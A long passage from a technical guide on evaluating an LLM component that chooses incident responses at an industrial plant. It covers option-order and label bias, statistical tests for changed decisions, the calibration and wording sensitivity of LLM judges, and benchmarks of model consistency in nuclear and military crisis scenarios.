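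Keeping the options in the same order makes the bias constant but doesn't remove it. The main test with 473 serious reports uses the plant's own order, so it would reveal a large effect but not its cause. Testing other orders during development can show the engineers the cause. It also shows what may happen when somebody adds a sixth response to the list.

Many systems can't keep their options in one fixed order. A security product may pick the most urgent of 20 alerts, an LLM-based agent may choose among 60 tools, and a search program may pass documents to the model in whatever order it found them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *Order Matters* reports similar sensitivity to order when models sorted lists, ranked documents or picked the odd word out. Order also affects models used as judges to compare two texts.

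Reordering is a fair test only if the order carries no information. Shuffling alerts that are listed newest first hides the order in which they arrived, unless each has a time stamp. An option worded "as above, and call the fire brigade" changes meaning when it moves. The plant's responses form a scale from mild to strong, which most reorderings break up, so the system may choose a different response only because the list has become harder to follow. The current order and its reverse both keep the scale intact, so the engineers should also compare those two separately.

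### Position and label

Many prompts label the options A to E and ask for a letter. The model may then favour whatever comes first, or it may favour the letter "A" wherever it appears. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated the two preferences by comparing the normal list with three altered versions. For the plant, these would be:

| What moves | Altered list |
|---|---|
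| Labels only | E no action, D send a technician, C isolate the area, B shut down the unit, A evacuate |
| Positions only | E evacuate, D shut down the unit, C isolate the area, B send a technician, A no action |
| Text under fixed labels | A evacuate, B shut down the unit, C isolate the area, D send a technician, E no action |

On the MMLU exam questions, Gemini Pro changed its answers to 19% of questions when only the labels moved, 32% when only the positions moved, and 36% when the option text moved under fixed labels. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 24%, 31% and 29%, so its preferences for certain labels and certain positions partly cancelled out. A tester who only moved the text under fixed labels would have underestimated the effect of position on GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the method still works.

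Reversing five options leaves the middle one in place, so none of the three lists tests for a preference for the third position or the letter C. The plant can avoid labels by asking for the response in words, and then it only has to test the effect of position.

### Choosing and recording the orders

Five options have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Testing 300 reports with the options in every order takes 36,000 calls, or 30 hours at three seconds per call. This is practical to do once, before the engineers settle on a list.

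For routine tests, the engineers can use the five cyclic rotations, moving the first response to the end each time, so that each response occupies each place exactly once. But rotations keep most neighbouring responses together, and "evacuate" directly follows "shut down the unit" in four of the five. The engineers can add the rotations of a second list that takes every other response from the first: no action, isolate the area, evacuate, send a technician, shut down the unit. Across the ten orders, every pair of responses appears side by side at least once.

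Longer lists require a sample of orders. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026) used every rotation for questions with three or five options and six random orders for questions with 12. It used the same six random orders for every 12-option question and every model, which keeps comparisons fair. However, with six random orders, a given option out of 12 has only a 41% chance of coming first at least once.

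Testers can solve this by choosing where the right option goes and shuffling the others. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly placed the document that contained the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last in sets of 20 documents.

The engineers need to save the order of the options with every reply and convert each letter to the option it stood for before comparing replies. If they compared letters, a component that always answered "C" would look perfectly stable, while one that correctly chose "evacuate" wherever it appeared in the list would look inconsistent. The code that reads the replies can also create an apparent position bias. Han (2026) found in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* that the scoring program had counted unusable replies, such as "AB" or a lone full stop, as the first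 option.

Finally, the engineers should run the original order again to measure run-to-run variation, as they did in the wording tests.

### Flip rate and positional skew

A report counts towards the flip rate if its response changes in at least one order tried. The rate rises with the number of orders, so the test report has to state that number. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on four-option questions. Its answers differed in 28% of comparisons between two orders, but 55% of the questions changed answer in at least one of eight orders.

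Positional skew measures how unevenly the chosen options are spread over the places in the list:

skew = ½ × Σ |q_j − 1/k|

where k is the number of options and q_j is the share of replies that chose the option in place j. With a full set of rotations, a component that looks only at content chooses each place equally often and has a skew of 0. If it chose first place in 28% of replies and each of the other four places in 18%, the skew would be ½ × (0.08 + 4 × 0.02) = 0.08. In other words, 8% of the replies would have to move to another place to even out the distribution.

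A model's decisions can be unstable even when its skew is low. In Han's test with three options, the model chose the three places in 31.8%, 34.1% and 34.2% of replies, a skew of 0.016. Yet it switched between answering and declining to answer on 7.8% of the questions. A model may favour the first place on some questions and the last on others, and these preferences cancel out in the total.

### Same accuracy, different decisions

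As with changes in wording, accuracy can stay the same while decisions change. Suppose the engineers run 1,000 reports in two orders:

| | Right in the second order | Wrong in the second order |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the first order | 880 | 50 |
| Wrong in the first order | 50 | 20 |

The component is 93% accurate with both orders, but changing the order made 50 correct responses wrong and corrected 50 others. It may also have replaced some of the 20 responses that were wrong both times with different wrong responses. If the newly wrong responses are too mild and the corrected ones were too strong, the second order is more dangerous than the first.

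McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such a table, compares the two groups of 50 and detects no difference. A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, especially in a small test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options in a 77-question law school admission test (LSAT). One small model's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.9%, and even that difference was not significant (p = 0.078).

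Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Testers choose a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and assume that the true difference is at least that large until the data rule it out. The common version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. This amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies within the margin. If b of n reports turned wrong and c turned right,

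difference = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For the table above, the difference is 0 and the standard error is √100 / 1,000, or one percentage point. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the two orders count as equivalent to within two points. They would still count as equivalent if 146 reports had changed, half in each direction.

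Equivalence testing is therefore useful for comparing averages, for example when choosing between candidate models. For serious reports, a two-point margin would be twice the failure rate the plant allows, and the engineers would still have to look at the individual changes.

### The early studies

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) published the best-known early result in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and reported performance gaps of about 13% to 75%. Han quotes the range as 13% to 85%, probably from the version published in 2024.

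Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the answer key to find the best and worst order for each question separately, so neither range means that reordering a list lowers a system's score by 75 or 85 points. On logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the normal order, 97.3% with the best orders and 84.2% with the worst. The 13-point gap between best and worst is the share of questions that GPT-4 got right in one order and wrong in another.

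They suggested that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options, because its preference for certain positions then decides the answer. Later evidence fits this explanation. Khan and Logesh L studied Laya, a small model that scores all the options in one pass instead of generating text. Reordering the options changed 54% of answers in the third of questions where Laya was least confident, compared with 8% in the third where it was most confident.

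Zheng et al. (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attributed models' sensitivity to option order mainly to preferences for particular labels. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with three commercial models, however, position mattered more than labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. A system that labels options with letters should be tested for both label and position preferences.

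### Evidence from 2026

Ku's study is the most reassuring. Ku tested eight models that produce intermediate reasoning before answering, using 1,037 questions from older LSATs. Each question had five options, as at the plant, and Ku ran it once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Turned wrong | Turned right | Share changed |
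|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the equivalence test with a margin of two points, both overall and in each of the two parts of the exam. QwQ-32B's accuracy stayed the same even though 32 of its answers went from right to wrong and 32 from wrong to right. The two small models changed their answers on 25% and 30% of questions.

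Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But the same balance could appear if the new order helped on some questions and hurt on others. Ku's repeated runs are better evidence for chance. Over five runs with the options in the same order, the 7B model gave the same answer every time to 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Run-to-run variation could explain much of the 7B model's 30%.

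The percentages include only changes between right and wrong answers. The exam was also easy for GPT-5, and the order of options can have little effect when a model is rarely uncertain. An incident report that two experienced engineers would interpret differently is a harder test.

Li and colleagues found larger effects. They placed the right answer to every MMLU question under A, then B, then C, then D, and subtracted the lowest of the four accuracies from the highest. The table gives this difference in percentage points for four of the eight models they tested, all with thinking mode (extended reasoning before the answer) switched off. "Step by step" means the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

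| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and that models with thinking mode are nearly immune. The second claim agrees with Ku's results, but Li's evidence for it comes from only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to remove. A large model with little bias in English can also have a lot in another language, as GPT-5.2 did in Chinese (20.8 points). Neither study included Polish, so the plant would have to repeat the order test with its Polish reports.

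Examples in the prompt can increase the bias. When Li and colleagues included five solved questions and asked for a direct answer, the difference for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They point out that the correct answers in such examples may not be evenly spread across the answer letters. If the plant's instructions contain sample reports, the engineers should check that the correct responses don't mostly come from the same part of the list.

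For retrieved documents, the differences ranged from 1.2 to 9.8 points, and most models did best when the relevant document came first or last. This would matter if the plant's system added records of earlier incidents to the prompt.

Han's study shows that the order of options can determine whether a model passes. Han tested a Korean model with 27 billion parameters, without intermediate reasoning, on questions about social groups where the text didn't contain the answer, so the right choice was "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. Using one fixed order instead of all three would have misstated the average by only 0.21 points, even though the answers to 7.8% of the questions changed with the order.

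Before testing, Han set a pass criterion of at least 93%. Across ten equally reasonable ways of arranging the options, the model scored between 92.60% and 93.16% on the full set of 8,139 questions. The same model failed under eight arrangements and passed under two, so the engineers should specify the order of the options in the pass criterion.

If the plant uses a large current model that reasons before answering, the effect on English reports is probably small. It could be much larger if the engineers turn off reasoning to save time or run a small model on their own machines. They would also have to test the exact version they install, because compressing a model to save memory can increase the skew. In a simulation by Khan and colleagues, storing the weights of Qwen3-0.6B in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the skew from 0.15 to 0.53.

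### Reducing the effect

The engineers can make the component less sensitive to order, but most remedies require extra calls to the model or need access that a hosted service may not provide.

| Remedy | Calls per report | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging or voting over rotations | 5 | Nothing for a vote, token probabilities for an average | Some order effects remain |
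| Label correction | 1, after a calibration run | Token probabilities | Assumes the same bias on every report |
| Scoring each option separately | 5 | A way to compare the scores | No direct comparison of options |
| Training on shuffled options | 1 | Access to the model's weights and training data | Creates a new model to test |
| Reasoning before the answer | 1, but longer | More time per reply | Doesn't help every model |

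Averaging over different orders gives mixed results. Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four rotations of the options, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%. However, the average over the original list's rotations and the average over the reversed list's rotations still gave different answers to 15% of the questions. For Laya, a vote over the orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7% and took 4.1 times as much computation. Wei and colleagues multiplied each option's probabilities from two opposite orders, which raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.3 to 4.6 points when the option text moved and the labels stayed in place.

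At 14 reports a day, using five orders would take only 70 calls, and the plant can run all five at once to avoid a delay. But a majority vote could overrule a single correct "evacuate", so the engineers might instead act on the strongest response, as with repeated runs, or send any disagreement to a supervisor. Neither of these rules would catch a mistake that the component makes in every order. The vote is also part of the system under test, and repeating the main test with 473 reports, ten runs and five orders would take 23,650 calls.

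Label correction takes less computation. Zheng et al. reorder the options on a small number of items to estimate the model's bias toward each label, then correct the remaining answers. In the simplest version, the program divides each label's probability by its average. Suppose the component gives A an average of 30% and each other letter 17.5%, although the responses were evenly spread over the letters. For one report, it gives A 36% and C 34%. After division, A scores 1.2 and C scores 1.9, so the program picks C.

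The correction only works if the bias is similar for every item, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the position a model favoured could depend on the question. Wei and colleagues tested a similar method on GPT-3.5. When they moved the option text and kept the labels fixed, the gain was about one point or less on four of six benchmarks. The largest gain, 9.6 points, was on a mathematics benchmark where GPT-3.5 had started at 12.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

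Scoring each option separately avoids order effects. The plant could ask whether each of the five responses fits the report, without mentioning the other four. The component might then accept both "isolate the area" and "evacuate", or neither, and the engineers would need a rule for each case. A related change to Laya kept all the options in one pass but stopped them from influencing each other through their positions. After Laya was retrained with that layout, reordering the options changed its answers on only 0.5% of questions, down from 25.8%.

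Khan and Logesh L also retrained Laya with its normal layout. The flip rate fell to 7.2% with the options shuffled during training and to 11.4% with the same examples unshuffled, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. Another language model had written and checked the questions, so they may be easier or harder than real ones.

### Combining order, wording and repeats

Order may also interact with wording. A typo could make the component less certain about a report, so that its place in the list decides the response. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive:

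300 reports × 6 wordings × 5 orders × 3 runs = 27,000 calls

Software testers have long had the same problem with settings that can interact. A program with five settings of three values each has 243 combinations. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues note in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* that 15 well-chosen tests include every pair of values at least once. Such a set, called a covering array, will expose any fault that appears whenever two particular values occur together.

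For the plant, the engineers can run each report once in each of the six wordings and change the order as they go:

| Report | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Wording 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 1 |
| 2 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
| 3 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
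| 4 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
| 5 | Order 5 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |

The pattern repeats from report 6. Every report appears in every wording and every order, and each combination of wording and order occurs 60 times. This takes 1,800 calls. Three runs of each report in its original wording and the plant's own order add 900 calls and measure the run-to-run variation. The total is 2,700 calls, a tenth of the number in the full design.

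Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a different kind of array to choose which orders to test. For four options, six of the 24 possible orders are enough to put any three options in every relative order: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. This tests how the wrong options affect each other, which a tester would miss by moving only the right one. But option A never comes third in these six orders and comes second in three of them, so they are unsuitable for measuring positional skew, and rotations are better for that purpose.

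The smaller design can miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of report, wording and order. It tests each report with only six of the 30 combinations of wording and order, so such a failure has a one in five chance of appearing. The engineers can then run all 30 combinations three times for each report whose response changed. For 40 such reports, this would take another 3,600 calls, bringing the total to 6,300, less than a quarter of the original 27,000.

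## Scoring outputs when there is no answer key

The tests so far require engineers to know the right response to every report. This is realistic for most reports, because the component only picks one of five responses. But engineers can't use an answer key to score free text, which can be right in many wordings, or choices on which experts disagree.

### Rules, human raters and model judges

Suppose the engineers also have the component write a short message to the shift supervisor, such as "Possible chlorine leak at pump 4. Keep everyone upwind and send nobody in without breathing apparatus." They can score these messages in three ways.

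| Test oracle | What it can check | Time for 1,000 messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Exact words, numbers, length | Seconds | Cannot interpret the advice |
| Human rater | Whether the advice would keep people safe | 33 hours at two minutes each | Raters disagree |
| Model judge | The same, if a written policy explains it | Minutes | Makes errors of its own, which testers have to measure |

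A program can check that a message names the location given in the report and stays under 60 words, but it can't reliably recognise dangerous advice. For example, a rule that bans "safe to enter" would miss "go in and have a look". The engineers should still run the automatic checks first, so that nobody has to read the messages that fail them.

Human raters can recognise such advice, but they don't always agree. Testers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

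κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave their labels at random in the same proportions. Suppose two engineers each mark 95 of 100 messages as safe and five as dangerous, and agree on 92. Then p_e is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and κ is only 0.16. The engineers agreed on 91 safe messages but on just one dangerous one.

### Checking a judge against people

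Testers often use an LLM judge to score all the outputs and compare a sample of its verdicts with human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) objects that researchers seldom justify the sample size, and that high agreement doesn't prove the judge and the people are rating the same thing. A judge at the plant might simply give long messages higher scores, and it would still agree with the engineers as long as the long messages happened to be the safe ones.

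Two engineers should therefore grade the same messages independently before using an LLM judge. If they often disagree, they need to clarify the grading policy. They should also set aside some of the graded messages to test the judge. *BiasTrace* (2026) used 21 human-labelled examples to choose a judge and its prompt, and 86 others to test it. It dropped two labels for which agreement (κ) stayed below 0.3.

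A judge's agreement with people is often compared with people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people labelled each of 90 outputs. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of comparisons, with a κ of 0.71, which was within 0.05 of the κ between people. This comparison can mislead if the judge is scored against an easier target than the people are. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, probably because the researchers compared it with the average of three human scores, which smooths out individual errors.

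A judge can also be poor even when its kappa with an expert is close to the kappa between two experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports κ = 0.52 between judge and expert and κ = 0.54 between two experts on a label with four values. Yet where both experts agreed, the judge matched them in only 44.9% of cases. Merging the four values into two raised this to 85.2%, so a plant that only needs to know whether a message is dangerous should not use a finer scale.

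The engineers also need results for each category. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated judge matched a human rater on 72 of 105 responses (69%). It matched 35 of 38 responses labelled as compliance and 18 of 21 refusals, but only 5 of 27 labelled as "safe help". Because there was only one rater, it is unclear whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed. The study also compared three versions of the judge's prompt, which produced the same label in about 75% of cases, but this does not measure the judge's agreement with people.

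### Correcting the judge's score

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The raw score is the share of outputs the judge accepts. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs it rejects. Testers estimate both from a calibration set labelled by people and by the judge.

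Suppose 10 of the plant's 1,000 messages are dangerous, and the judge accepts 97% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the dangerous ones. It accepts about 960 good messages and two dangerous ones, for a raw score of 96.2%. The corrected score is (0.962 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.8 − 1), or 99%, which is the true share of good messages.

Errors by the judge also shrink the measured differences between systems. Lee and colleagues simulate a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. With this judge, a real improvement of ten percentage points raises the raw score by only six. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

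The size of the calibration set limits how precise the correction can be. With the same judge and a raw score of 30%, the researchers needed about 200 human-labelled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. If the plant's calibration set had 100 good and 100 dangerous messages, its corrected score of 99% would have a margin of error of more than four points, so the engineers couldn't tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 4%.

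Testers might do better to ignore the LLM judge and have people grade a random sample of outputs. According to Lee and colleagues, a fixed number of human labels is better spent on calibrating a judge only if the judge is accurate enough. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, and just over 99% when 99% of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

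For rare dangerous messages, the judge is more useful as a filter. In the example, it rejects about 38 messages, which an engineer can read in little over an hour. These include eight of the ten dangerous messages, but the judge accepts the other two. By the zero-failure formula, the judge would have to catch 59 dangerous messages out of 59 to show that it misses fewer than 5%. A good component won't produce that many, so the engineers have to write some themselves. The correction formula still works when the calibration set has a higher share of bad outputs than the test, as long as the judge recognises them equally well in both. Dangerous advice invented by an engineer may be more obvious than the component's own mistakes, so the judge's measured specificity may be too high.

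### Judges that react to the wording of the policy

Rewriting a grading policy without changing its meaning can change a validated judge's verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a safety policy. They rewrote the policy, and three annotators checked that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold.

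The researchers also ran the unchanged prompt three times at temperature zero, measured how often the verdict changed, and subtracted that baseline rate. The table gives the baseline and the additional changes in percentage points.

| Judge | Baseline | Sentences restructured | Words replaced | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 |
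| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest effect, although their results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without the baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording, even though most of its changes were run-to-run variation. The judges did respond to the policy's content. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

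For the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts occurred on clear cases after rewrites that kept the same meaning. The paper calls these changes measurement failures, but the count includes ordinary run-to-run variation. For example, the share is 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though rewording caused no more changes than running the same prompt again.

Most of the experiments used small, cheap judges and one short English policy. With a different policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least to the most sensitive of the four small judges, so the plant would have to test its judge with its own policy. The engineers should also freeze the whole policy document, because adding irrelevant details such as a version number or a committee's note changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, including changes from run-to-run variation.

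The order of a rubric, the list of grades or criteria that a judge applies, can also affect the grade it gives. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge picking a grade from 1 to 5 is answering a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges with ten arrangements of the grades, in which each grade appeared in each position equally often. If position had no effect, a judge would choose the grade in any given position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last grade listed 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time.

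When judges scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria changed one criterion's average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. The order of the grades also affected which of four candidate texts scored highest. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over ten orders instead of over ten runs in one order, the winner changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. The candidates were probably often close, so these figures matter more for choosing a winner than for detecting a dangerous message.

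Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with people, and averaging over three gave 70% of that improvement. Averaging ten runs in one order gave only 8% of it. The study did not include the latest commercial models.

### When experts disagree

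A better judge can't settle a case on which the experts disagree. If a report describes a dizzy colleague, one engineer at the plant may want to send a technician to help, while another may want to isolate the area in case of gas. If the engineers drop such reports from the test, the remaining reports are easier than those the component will receive.

Testers can keep disputed reports by having three engineers independently mark every response they would accept. A response that none of them accepts is wrong, and one that only some accept is disputed. Suppose that, in a test of 300 reports, two responses are wrong and nine are disputed. The failure rate is then between 0.7% and 3.7%, depending on who is right. If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, more test items wouldn't settle whether the component meets it. The plant's management has to decide how cautious the component should be.

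In some fields, testers cannot define even a range of acceptable answers. They can instead describe which options a model chooses, how consistently it chooses them, and what changes its choice.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to nuclear policy. The benchmark comes from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the data company Scale AI. Its makers don't endorse using language models for nuclear decisions, but they expect the models to influence the analysis that reaches decision-makers.

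Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios.

| Domain | Scenarios | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | None, conventional threat, conventional force, nuclear threat, nuclear use |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate or not |
| Non-proliferation (stopping another state's nuclear programme) | 25 | No, middle or high intervention |
| Proliferation (whether to seek nuclear weapons) | 25 | Seek them or not |

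In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The researchers varied which country was the decision-maker and added sentences that raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times at temperature 1, giving 380,560 responses. A program shuffled the options for every run and recorded their order.

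The table shows the results for escalation. The percentages of nuclear choices are averages in which each scenario has equal weight.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |
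| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.2% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |

Across all models, all five runs gave the same answer on 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The 43% depends on the number of runs. A model that picked its usual option 84% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on only about 42% of prompts. The 24% is harder to dismiss because it counts only switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

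For proliferation, the five runs agreed on 99% of prompts because nearly every response was against seeking nuclear weapons. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which, like κ, measures agreement corrected for chance, was about zero for DeepSeek. When almost all answers are the same, a few exceptions determine the coefficient. The plant would have the same problem with rare dangerous messages, so it should report the raw counts alongside the coefficient.

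The share of nuclear threats or use depended heavily on which country was in the decision-maker's role. Averaged over the models, it was 31.1% for North Korea, 19.9% for Pakistan and 9.6% for the United States. GLM-4.7's share ranged from 9.5% for Israel to 55% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and different advice may be appropriate.

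The added sentences had smaller effects. Telling the models that the threat was existential and that some advisers favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but didn't significantly change it for the other five models. A version about a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek (5.4 points). These sentences add information about the crisis, so a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, whereas it would be one after a harmless rewording.

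To check whether the listed options were adequate, the researchers also reran 17 prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 40 of 136 responses, including 14 of 24 on arms control, and all 14 of those proposed cooperation with conditions. Two of the researchers separately matched each of the 40 proposals to the closest listed option. For 28 proposals, at least one of them picked the option that the model had chosen most often in the main test. The original options therefore cover most of what the models would recommend, but a choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves out the most natural answer to many arms control questions.

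### Repetition and reordering in the same runs

Each of the five runs used a new random draw and, in escalation, almost always a new order of options. If a model threatens nuclear force in one run and recommends restraint in the next, either change could have caused the difference. The published agreement rates therefore measure the two effects together.

Jensen and colleagues counted how often each model chose the option in each position. In escalation, the shares ranged from 16.5% to 22.7%, close to the 20% expected without position bias. In arms control, Llama chose the second option 65% of the time and the first 35%. The researchers don't consider these differences a major concern. But a model would produce the same split as Llama if it chose the second option regardless of content in 30% of its replies and judged only by content in the rest.

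As in Han's test, an even split doesn't rule out an effect of order. To separate order from chance, testers need runs in which the order stays fixed, like the baseline that Weng and colleagues measured or the fixed-order runs in Xu's study. For example, they could run each model ten times on each of 500 prompts, five times in one randomly chosen order and once in each of five different orders. With eight models, this would take 40,000 calls. If two runs disagree 12% of the time when the order is the same and 20% of the time when it differs, then reordering accounts for eight percentage points.

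The existing data may contain part of the answer, because the researchers released the order used in every run. Arms control questions have only two possible orders, so about half of all pairs of runs on the same prompt share an order by chance, and anyone could compare those pairs with the rest. Escalation questions have 120 possible orders, so only about 490 of each model's roughly 59,000 pairs would share one, but that is enough for a rough estimate.

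### Crisis simulations in free text

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had already found that models gave unstable advice when they weren't given a list of options. They described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked five models what the US president should do. Each simulation produced 20 responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.

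To compare the responses, they used BERTScore, which represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on its context and matches similar tokens between two texts. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus the BERTScore, averaged over all 190 pairs of responses. They first tested the score on texts with known changes. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of a difference in meaning.

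All five models exceeded that level. Two GPT-4 responses with a score of 0.73 both recommended talks, but one held back further troops while the other authorised non-lethal force against militia vessels. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and set the temperature to zero. According to the abstract, rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. The detailed results support this only for low temperatures, since rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at 0.2 and much less than sampling at 1.

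The score also doesn't measure how much the difference between two texts matters. "Send the crew in" and "Do not send the crew in" share most of their words and might get a low score, while two sensible plans with different details might get a high one. The engineers at the plant would still have to read the messages. Shrivastava and colleagues read some of the responses to confirm that they differed. They acknowledge that they used only one type of conflict and that four of their five models came from OpenAI. All five are now old.

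### Consistency as evidence

If a report has only one right response, two different responses to it can't both be right. Engineers can use this to find a minimum error rate without an answer key. Suppose they run 1,000 such reports through the system twice and get different responses for 40 of them. Each of those 40 pairs contains at least one wrong response, so at least 40 of the 2,000 responses are wrong, an error rate of at least 2%.

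The same argument applies to the nuclear benchmark if only one side of the nuclear threshold is right in each scenario. In that case, at least one run in five was on the wrong side for 24% of escalation prompts, so at least 4.8% of all responses were wrong. Someone who thinks a nuclear threat and a conventional one could both be defensible in the same scenario would reject that assumption. Even so, a decision-maker who saw only one run would receive advice that depended partly on chance.

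Consistency does not guarantee a low error rate. A component that answers "no action" to every report is perfectly consistent, but it misses every report that requires action. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. To show that a consistent answer is right, the plant needs outside evidence, such as independent assessments by engineers or the known outcomes of past incidents.

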